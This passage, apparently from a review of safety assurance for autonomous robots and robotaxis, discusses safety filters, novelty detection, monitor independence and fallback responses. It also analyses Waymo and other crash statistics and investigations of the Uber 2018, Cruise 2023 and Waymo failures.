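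The calculation is fast enough for real machines. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports enforcing 168 such limits on a robot arm more than 1,000 times a second. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025), the filter keeps the robot inside an egg-shaped region once a stitch has begun, so that it can't pull the needle violently and tear the tissue. The filter backs up software that tries to recognise unfamiliar situations.

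Tissue makes the guarantee harder to obtain. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) concerns a robot that cuts diseased tissue from the lining of the gut. The paper notes that barrier functions usually rely on a model of the system, which is difficult to derive for a robot in contact with tissue. It uses a version that only requires the arm to follow speed commands accurately. This is a good trade, because engineers can measure on a bench how well an arm follows commands. But the method proves only that the blade stays out of a region of space. If a second instrument pulls the tissue and shifts a blood vessel 5 millimetres, leaving it 2 millimetres outside its no-go zone, the filter will let the blade reach it.

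Reachability analysis calculates every position that a moving object could occupy within stated limits. If a pedestrian can move at no more than 2 metres per second, after one second they are within a circle of 2 metres' radius around their starting point. The car accepts a new manoeuvre only if the manoeuvre, followed by an emergency stop, avoids every such region at every moment. If the check fails, the car carries out the emergency stop it verified in the previous round.

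The regions grow quickly. The pedestrian's circle covers about 13 square metres after one second and about 200 after four, so if the car predicts too far ahead, the regions may block the whole street. Engineers can shrink them by assuming, for example, that pedestrians stay on the pavement, but then the proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

Sifakis objects that filters and shields give only local protection. A car edging into a junction may pass the check at every step and still be stranded in the middle when the lights change. Ma and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which the world model would predict further ahead and supply information about hidden areas, likely conflicts and room to recover, while the separate filter would enforce the limits. The world model would also check whether the filter's assumptions fit the current evidence. If they didn't, the machine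 would gather more information, hand over the decision or decline to act.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

A monitor can look for signs that a situation is new to the model. One common sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. If five networks predict nearly the same position for an oncoming car in two seconds' time, the planner uses the prediction. If the predicted positions are 10 metres apart, the car slows down. But networks with similar training can make the same mistake. Jha and colleagues see no reason to assume that the members of an ensemble fail independently, so agreement among them that a road is empty is poor evidence that it is.

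Another method trains a network to compress and rebuild familiar images. A badly rebuilt image suggests that the scene is unlike the training data. Jha and colleagues consider such checks prudent but say that changing a few pixels can often defeat them. They prefer to run the world model forwards to predict each sensor's next reading, and treat a large difference between the prediction and the actual reading as a surprise. Either a pedestrian stepping into the road or a faulty sensor would cause a surprise, so the machine then has to determine which has happened.

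Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a limit on new errors that holds at a known rate. Suppose a maker compares a model's forecasts of pedestrians' positions with what happened in 99 recorded cases and sorts the errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 0.8 metres, the car draws a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around each new forecast. The pedestrian will be inside it at least 95% of the time, whatever the shape of the error distribution. In general, for n cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the limit is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

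This result requires the new case to come from the same population as the recorded ones, so it doesn't cover novel situations. The limit can also be right on average but too wide on clear days and too narrow in fog. Zheng and colleagues point to newer limits that vary with the state of the system. These can help in fog if the maker has recorded it, but not in conditions the maker hasn't recorded.

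The same procedure can set the alarm threshold of a novelty detector. It controls the rate of false alarms on familiar scenes, since the maker has plenty of those for calibration, but it does not guarantee how often the detector misses novel situations, because nobody has a representative sample of them.

A maker needs to report both rates for rare events. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is truly novel, and a detector catches 90% of those but also raises false alarms on 1% of familiar scenes. In a million scenes, it catches 90 of the 100 novel ones, misses 10 and raises about 10,000 false alarms. More than 99% of its alarms are false, and a robotaxi that braked hard for each one would endanger the traffic behind it. Lowering the false-alarm rate to one in a million would fix that, but the detector would probably miss more novel scenes. A missed novel scene can lead to errors like that of the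 robot in the rabbit cadaver, whose software jumped to the last phase of the operation when given unfamiliar images.

Checking whether the safety case's assumptions hold is often easier than detecting novelty in general. Zou gives the example of a vehicle that its maker has validated for certain visibility and sensor conditions, and that must keep checking whether those conditions hold. Some assumptions can be measured directly. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could briefly apply its brakes now and then to check how well they work, which would test the deceleration of 4 metres per second squared assumed in the following-distance proof.

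Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related use of monitors, called safety performance indicators. If a safety case assumes that cars keep one metre away from pedestrians, the company counts how often a car comes closer. Frequent violations by one car may mean that its sensors are dirty. Frequent violations across the fleet suggest that part of the safety case is wrong, and the company can find this out before anyone is hurt.

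### Writing down what depends on what

To monitor an assumption, engineers must know which safety limits depend on it. Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose recording these dependencies in a formal causal model that software can check. The model covers the surroundings, the context and the machine's condition, and combines fixed rules with probabilities and causal links.

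In an invented example of how such a model could work, fog reduces visibility, visibility limits how far away the car can detect a pedestrian, and that distance limits the safe speed. Suppose the car detects pedestrians at 80% of the visible distance. If visibility is 50 metres, the detection distance is 40 metres and the highest safe speed is 69 km/h, with the usual half-second delay and braking of 6 metres per second squared. Setting visibility to 25 metres lowers the detection distance to 20 metres and the safe speed to 46 km/h. The model gives the run-time monitor a speed limit for each level of visibility. Crash records can't provide these limits reliably because human drivers slow down in fog.

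Zou and colleagues illustrate their method by analysing hazards and deriving safety requirements for driving examples. The examples show that engineers can trace a requirement back to the condition behind it. Because they are worked examples rather than vehicle trials, they provide no evidence that a monitor built this way would catch more dangers. The result also depends on someone drawing the right links in the diagram. If the diagram omits dirt on the camera, the car may keep to 69 km/h on a clear day even when dirt has cut the camera's range to less than 20 metres.

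### A planner and monitor that share a camera

Makers often multiply the failure rates of a planner and its monitor as if the two failed independently, which greatly lowers the estimated rate of joint failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems should detect every object, and conclude that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate them. This figure can be reconstructed using the rule of three, by which 100,000 hours without a dangerous error support an upper limit of 3 errors per 100,000 hours for each system. If the systems fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is at most 9 in 10 billion, or about one in a billion.

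If 1% of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as low sun shining into a shared camera, the chance that both fail rises more than 300-fold, to about 3 in 10 million. In the example from Stanford Law School, where a pallet blocks the one camera, the monitor would be useless for every hazard behind the pallet, even if its code had been proved correct.

Jha and colleagues explain why it is hard to avoid sharing sensing between the monitor and the planner. A monitor with its own simple sensors can brake at the last second, but it has no information about the planner's intentions. If the planner steers wide of a cyclist, a separate lane-keeping monitor might steer back towards the cyclist. A monitor that evaluates the whole plan needs a model of the world about as good as the planner's. If conventional software could build that model, the planner could use it too.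 If building it takes a learned network, the monitor has the same assurance problem as the planner, and the second network would probably get less development and testing than the first. Jha and colleagues therefore favour letting such a monitor share much of the planner's sensing, and concentrating on making the shared model accurate.

Waymo's validation layer appears to share some information with the system that generates the car's paths. The World Decoder, part of Waymo's foundation model, produces both the paths and "signals for trajectory validation". The validation layer is separate software, but if it relies on those signals or on the same list of objects, it can reject a path through a listed pedestrian and still approve one through a pedestrian missing from the list. Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, which helps because different kinds of sensor are more likely to fail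 at different times. How much this helps depends on whether the validation layer can still use a radar reading that the fusion network has discarded.

An assessor can test whether the planner and monitor fail independently by collecting scenes in which the planner failed to detect something and measuring how often the monitor failed on the same scenes. If the monitor misses 1% of pedestrians overall but 60% of the ones the planner missed, the two are not independent, and multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how often both fail. The monitor would have to catch about 300 of the planner's misses in a row to support a claim that it catches at least 99% of them. A track team can also deliberately create common causes of failure by covering a lens, shining a lamp into it or placing a pallet in front of it.

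### When there is no safe stop

When a monitor detects a problem, the system needs a safe way to respond. Stanford Law School lists slowing down, stopping, asking a person for help and switching to a simpler controller. For a car, stopping is usually the right choice, and Koopman and colleagues make it the normal response when a car leaves its operational design domain. But stopping can also cause harm. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged an injured pedestrian while trying to pull over.

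A fixed warehouse arm can usually stop in place, but a suction gripper must keep its vacuum or it will drop the box. A mobile robot needs its full protective distance to stop before it reaches a person.

A surgical robot holding a bleeding vessel closed may have no safe way to stop. If it lets go, the patient bleeds. If it locks its joints, the patient's breathing may move the vessel and tear it against the fixed instrument. If it withdraws, it may tear the vessel and leave it bleeding. In a hypothetical case, a released vessel loses 200 millilitres of blood a minute, and the surgeon needs three minutes to remove the instruments and reach it by hand. The patient loses 600 millilitres, more than a typical blood donation.

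The least bad response is probably to stop cutting, keep a steady grip, let the arm move gently with the tissue and call the surgeon. This fallback requires power, a working force sensor and software that responds correctly, so it needs nearly as much assurance as the function it replaces. The maker also has to show that a surgeon can take over the grip without releasing it first.

A surgical robot could reduce the problem with a check like the emergency-stop check for cars. Before each step, it would confirm that it could pause safely if the step went wrong. In gallbladder removal, for example, it would not begin to cut a duct or artery until clips had closed both sides, so that stopping halfway would cause little bleeding. This works for dangers that the surgeon or the software can predict, but it helps much less when the blade reaches a vessel that neither had detected.

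## Records of machines in service

Calculating an injury rate requires both the number of injuries and the amount of work the machines did over the same period. For most deployed machines, the public can see only the number of injuries. Waymo publishes both, so the best evidence about machines in service comes from one company's robotaxis in a few American cities.

### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of people driving in the same areas and counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

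| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | −95% |

The intervals come from applying Waymo's statistical method to the crash counts implied by its rates, about 183, 80 and 3. At the benchmark rate, there would have been about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, so three is a very good result. But Waymo leaves out cases for which it couldn't get a police report. If three of those had been serious, the rate would double, though it would still be about 90% below the benchmark.

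The benchmark starts with police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes motorways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but adds two vehicles to the human total, while a robotaxi that hits a human driver adds only one vehicle to its fleet's total. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing robotaxis with the crash rate would make them look much worse than they are.

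NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, while robotaxi companies must report every one they know about. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's injury rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%.

The choice of area affects the benchmark more than the correction for under-reporting does. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the wider urban area, which includes Oakland, and got 1.27 without the correction. The correction explains only a small part of that fivefold gap. They found Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was 76% below even this lower benchmark.

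### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. In about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this test.

| | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
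|---|---|---|---|
| All such crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Crashes with a known, non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the robotaxis. The cyclist figure comes from three crashes, so it can't show whether Waymo was better or worse than people. Waymo's later data are more informative. They include 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark.

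About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as crashes that injured someone. The airbag rate is therefore a fairer measure than the injury rate of how well the car avoids serious collisions.

The latest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction the paper found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the data to June 2026, Waymo had 15 injury crashes of this kind, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. This is encouraging evidence about manoeuvres such as left turns, at least on the streets where Waymo operates.

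### What American companies must report

These crash counts come from reporting under an order NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has applied since June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

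A robotaxi company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It reports less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the robotaxi hit the other vehicle. Until June 2025, the rule covered crashes with any property damage, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. A fall in the number of reports since then therefore doesn't show that the cars have become safer.

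For cars that only assist a human driver, the order no longer covers crashes that qualified solely because the car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises this change.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its ODD, and the description of what happened. An outsider needs all three to judge whether a crash arose from a novel situation. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the descriptions were at least partly blacked out, and that some companies had blacked out the whole text.

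### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and Waymo's competitors publish little or none. Teoh and colleagues found ten Zoox crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Whether that is a good or bad record depends on the mileage, since ten crashes would be bad over one million miles but good over 20 million.

Tesla withheld the descriptions of its first robotaxi crashes in 2025. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla later filed four more crash reports, one classified as a remote-operator collision. Tesla's published safety statistics mainly cover cars with a human driver watching the road, so they measure the person and the software together.

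Crash counts can still expose a defect. NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi developer Avride after 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In August 2026 Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride said that its incidents per mile had fallen, but that can't be verified from the public crash reports.

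China has no public database of individual robotaxi crashes comparable to NHTSA's. Baidu said in late 2025 that its Apollo Go cars averaged one airbag deployment per 10.14 million kilometres, or about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.29 counting airbags in any vehicle and 0.05 counting only those in its own cars. Baidu's rate falls between these two, so it is impossible to tell which company did better without knowing which definition Baidu used.

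### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the American traffic death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Waymo had driven almost exactly that far by June 2026. When Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation in 2016, they got 275 million miles, which they said would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving.

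The full-year rate is a better basis for comparison than the newest quarterly rate, because fewer people tend to die in the first quarter than in later ones. The quarterly rate is lower, at 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). Using it would raise the requirement to 303 million miles.

Waymo's record does include deaths, however. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but statistics for human drivers also include crashes they did not cause.

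The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a city fleet because it includes motorways and country roads, and because it counts deaths, whereas a fleet would count its vehicles in fatal crashes. Data from Teoh and colleagues give a better benchmark. On city streets, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate a rate no higher than each benchmark.

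| Deaths or fatal crashes on the fleet's record | National death rate | Fatal crashes on city streets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million miles | 136 million miles |
| 1 | 431 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 352 million |

On the city-street benchmark, 271 million miles with one fatal crash would be enough to show a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers have, but two fatal crashes over that distance would be too many. The insurers' study covered 50 million miles without a fatal crash, but average human drivers would do the same about a third of the time.

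Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish deaths separately. It cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator, so they can't replace data from real driving.

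### Objections to the record

#### The software keeps changing

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software, and the current version may have driven only a small part of them. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, and more than 80% do date from 2025 or later. It also says that safety researchers routinely combine data from different versions of a technology, and that it assesses each new release separately. But a bad update can go unnoticed for months in an average over many versions.

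Bayesian statistics offers a compromise, in which the analyst counts the old version's record at a discount. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the estimated crash rate is roughly

(w × old crashes + new crashes) / (w × old miles + new miles)

Suppose the old version had 134 injury crashes in 200 million miles and the new one has had 6 in 5 million. If the old record counts fully (w = 1), the estimate is 0.68 per million miles, and the update looks harmless. With w = 0.1 the estimate is 0.78, and with the old record ignored (w = 0) it is 1.2. An engineer could justify a high weight after a change to the passenger display, but not after a change to the planner. Insurers use a similar weighting, called credibility, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to robotaxis whose operating conditions change.

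In 2020 Bev Littlewood and colleagues showed that this reasoning can mislead even when the new software is better. An assessor who simply starts from beliefs about the old version's reliability will be too optimistic about the new one. It is safer to give the old record limited weight and release the new version to a small part of the fleet first.

#### The roads may be easy

Analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this by using human crashes from the same areas. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, which may make Waymo's record look worse by comparison, because driving late at night is riskier. In the insurers' study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

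Waymo's cars are also newer than average, but this explains very little of the difference in injury claims. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

None of this shows how the cars would do in a new city. The cities in Waymo's data get little or no snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. They add that beating the average driver doesn't make a car safe, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The UN rules and British law require the standard of a competent and careful driver, but nobody has the mileage figures to calculate such a driver's crash rate.

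#### People help the cars

Waymo's cars can request information from remote staff in unusual situations. The crash record therefore reflects the performance of the cars and staff together. Passengers and pedestrians need to know this combined performance, but it is weaker evidence about the software alone. If a storm caused hundreds of cars to request help at once, the staff might take much longer to respond than they did during the recorded miles. Waymo says an outside auditor found that its remote-assistance programme follows industry best practice, but an audit of procedures can't show how they would work in such a storm.

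### Surgical robots

Makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. In 2016 Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed the 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in 14.7% of the reports, and instruments moved unintentionally in 8.6%. Using estimates of the number of operations, the researchers calculated about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations.

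That history concerns robots that copied a surgeon's hand movements. A 2022 study by Nicolas Pagani and colleagues covers robots that are closer to automation because they guide a surgeon's cuts in joint replacement. Among about 200 reports, the most common problem was unexpected movement of the robotic arm.

Calculating a rate of injuries or malfunctions from reports requires a count of procedures. Suppose the FDA receives 50 injury reports about a robot used in 10,000 operations and 200 about another used in 100,000. The first has the higher rate of reported injuries, at 0.5% compared with 0.2%. Intuitive publishes a count of da Vinci procedures that could be used to calculate a rate for its robots, but the injury count would still be unreliable because hospitals don't report every injury and a report doesn't establish that the robot caused it. Reporting practices also change. Intuitive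 attributed a steep rise in malfunction reports after 2012 to a change in what it reported, not to worse instruments.

Researchers can avoid these problems by starting with patients instead of reports. In 2023 Stanley Kalata and colleagues studied insurance records for about a million older Americans who had their gallbladders removed. Within a year, 0.7% of patients who had robotic surgery needed surgical repair of a bile duct injury, compared with 0.2% of those who had ordinary keyhole surgery. The researchers tried to correct for differences between patients, but some of the surgeons may still have been learning to use the robot. Surgeons also made the decisions, so the result doesn't show that a robot would choose worse movements by itself. The 0.2% rate can still serve as a target for autonomous surgery. A robot would need to remove about 1,500 gallbladders without such an injury to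 show that it matches that rate, whereas the SRT-H trial covered only eight pig gallbladders.

Wrong predictions would be hard to identify even with a complete database. If an automated arm tears scarred tissue, the surgeon may report a tear without knowing that the model underestimated the tissue's stiffness. An investigator would need the robot's log of its predictions.

### Warehouse robots

American warehouses report their injuries and the hours worked, so anyone can calculate an injury rate for each site. The public totals don't show which injuries involved a robot.

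Most of the evidence concerns Amazon, and it conflicts. In 2020 the journalist Will Evans used internal records to show that serious injuries were more than 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its conventional ones from 2016 to 2019. Amazon said that in 2022 its robotic sites had, per hour worked, 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer injuries that kept people off work. More recently, Gordon Burtch and colleagues found that robots were associated with about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones.

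The last result suggests how both earlier claims could be partly true. Robots that bring shelves to workers save them from walking long distances and climbing ladders, but the workers then repeat the same reach and twist all day, often faster. Evans reported that some workers' targets rose from about 100 items an hour to as many as 400. Robotic sites may also be larger and newer, handle different goods and hire more people for busy seasons. If injuries rise after robots arrive, the higher targets may be the cause, and slower work could reduce injuries without any change to the robots.

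Most of these robots carried shelves within areas closed to workers, so the comparisons measure how automation changes people's jobs and provide almost no evidence about whether a picking robot can predict which boxes will fall. Deaths are a little easier to trace. Larry Layne, of the American government's workplace-safety research institute, identified 41 deaths involving robots in all American workplaces from 1992 to 2017. But no one knows how many hours people spent near robots over those years, so the count gives no death rate.

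### What a good average leaves out

A crash rate adds up many situations, each multiplied by how often it occurs:

crash rate = Σ (encounters per mile) × (chance of a crash per encounter)

Suppose a robotaxi meets a rare situation once in a million miles and injures someone in one of every ten encounters. The situation accounts for only 0.1 of the car's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so the average still looks excellent. If the company expands to a city where the situation is ten times as common, the rate there will be 1.57, even though the car handles each situation as well as before.

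Some dangerous mistakes hardly affect the crash rate. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that regulators are investigating whether a software fix stopped Waymo cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, because reports of such passes continued. If a car hit a child in one of every 1,000 illegal passes, a fleet that made 20 such passes a year would hit a child about once every 50 years, so its crash rate would give no useful warning.

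The head of NHTSA has also told companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026). The incidents include cars driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). A patient could die because an ambulance arrived late, and crash statistics would not include the death.

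Companies could publish results for particular situations alongside the overall average, such as how many stopped school buses their cars encountered and how many they passed illegally. About 3,000 correct stops in a row would support the claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and a large fleet could record that many quickly after each software change. This method only covers situations that someone has thought to count.

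## Investigations of individual failures

Crash rates show how often a machine fails but rarely why. When investigators can read a machine's logs, they can compare what its software predicted with what happened next. In driving, they have used such comparisons to trace several crashes and traffic violations to wrong predictions by cars in which nothing had broken. There is much less evidence about surgical and warehouse robots.

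The credibility of an explanation depends partly on who wrote it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, examined the Uber crash described below. Cruise hired a consultancy to analyse its crash, and Waymo explains its failures in the recall reports it files with the government. Open investigations have established little beyond the basic facts.

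### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show, was looking down until about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

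| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
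| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Software needs at least two positions to calculate an object's speed. Whenever Uber's software changed an object's label, it discarded the positions recorded under the old one, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If a label lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software predicted the object's path from those positions and an assumed goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to travel along its lane. Both predictions were wrong because the woman was walking steadily across the road.

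When the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 48 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the software's limit, would have stopped it in about 38 metres, including a half-second delay. But the software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent braking. The software also was not designed to brake hard to soften a collision it couldn't avoid. The car hit her at 63 km/h. Full braking from the 1.2-second mark would have cut that to roughly 30 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to act.

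According to The Nation Thailand, the NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. Both findings concern the people who should have prevented the crash. The prediction error is still important because a car without a safety driver would have had nobody to correct it.

Uber could have found the fault on a test track. Its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained those drivers with motorised dummies that did the same. Testing the software with these dummies, one of them pushing a bicycle, would probably have exposed the fault. Uber had not fixed it even though its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

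After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to consider that pedestrians might intend to cross away from a crosswalk, and to brake without the pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the changes work for this crash, but weaker evidence that they work for others. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off while driving the car. The brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the rest. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but the result still supports keeping a simple safety system alongside a complex planner.

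### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence of events from a redacted analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent that Cruise (2024) published. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The robotaxi took no precautions because its software did not consider that other road users might collide with each other. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently, and the robotaxi eventually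 braked for an unidentified object. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. That would have required a much faster reaction than the half-second in the earlier stopping-distance examples.

The dragging had a different cause. Cruise's software chose how to respond to a crash partly based on the type of object hit and the side of the car involved. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, and the software wrongly registered a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that two other errors, about the woman's location and the car's own, prevented an emergency stop. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off to find a safer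 place to park. Remote staff connected when it was already moving. It stopped only because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was the kind of case ISO 21448 covers, in which a system causes harm without malfunctioning. Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as an "insane hypothetical". That is fair for the first impact but much less so for the dragging, because a person can end up under a car after many kinds of crash. Engineers could have tested the response in simulation by placing a person under the car, giving the software a false report of a side impact, and checking whether the car moved. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have avoided the dragging entirely.

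Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, stressed that the crash would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. Koopman agrees that this is narrowly true but argues that robotaxis must cope with other people's mistakes. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise therefore never built up a substantial record of the updated software in driverless service.

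### A pickup that pointed the wrong way

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo said that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the two trucks were persistently facing different directions.

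A car normally travels in roughly the direction it points, or straight backwards, so a forecaster trained on ordinary traffic may rely on this. Suppose a towed vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second, 20 degrees away from the direction it points. If the forecaster predicts that the vehicle will go where it points, the predicted position two seconds later will be almost 7 metres too far to one side, and a blocked lane may look clear.

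The second collision is evidence that the first was not a fluke. It also illustrates a risk peculiar to fleets, since every car with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day. Engineers could have looked for the error with little effort by taking a recorded scene with a tow truck and rotating the towed vehicle in simulation. Waymo finished updating its cars in January 2024 and filed a recall covering 444 of them the following month.

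### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at such a bus in September 2025, then drove around its front, near children getting off, and down its other side.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this behaviour to an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had long designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The rule about priority vehicles hadn't changed, but the new predictions sometimes triggered it after a car had stopped for a school bus. The software then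 treated the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

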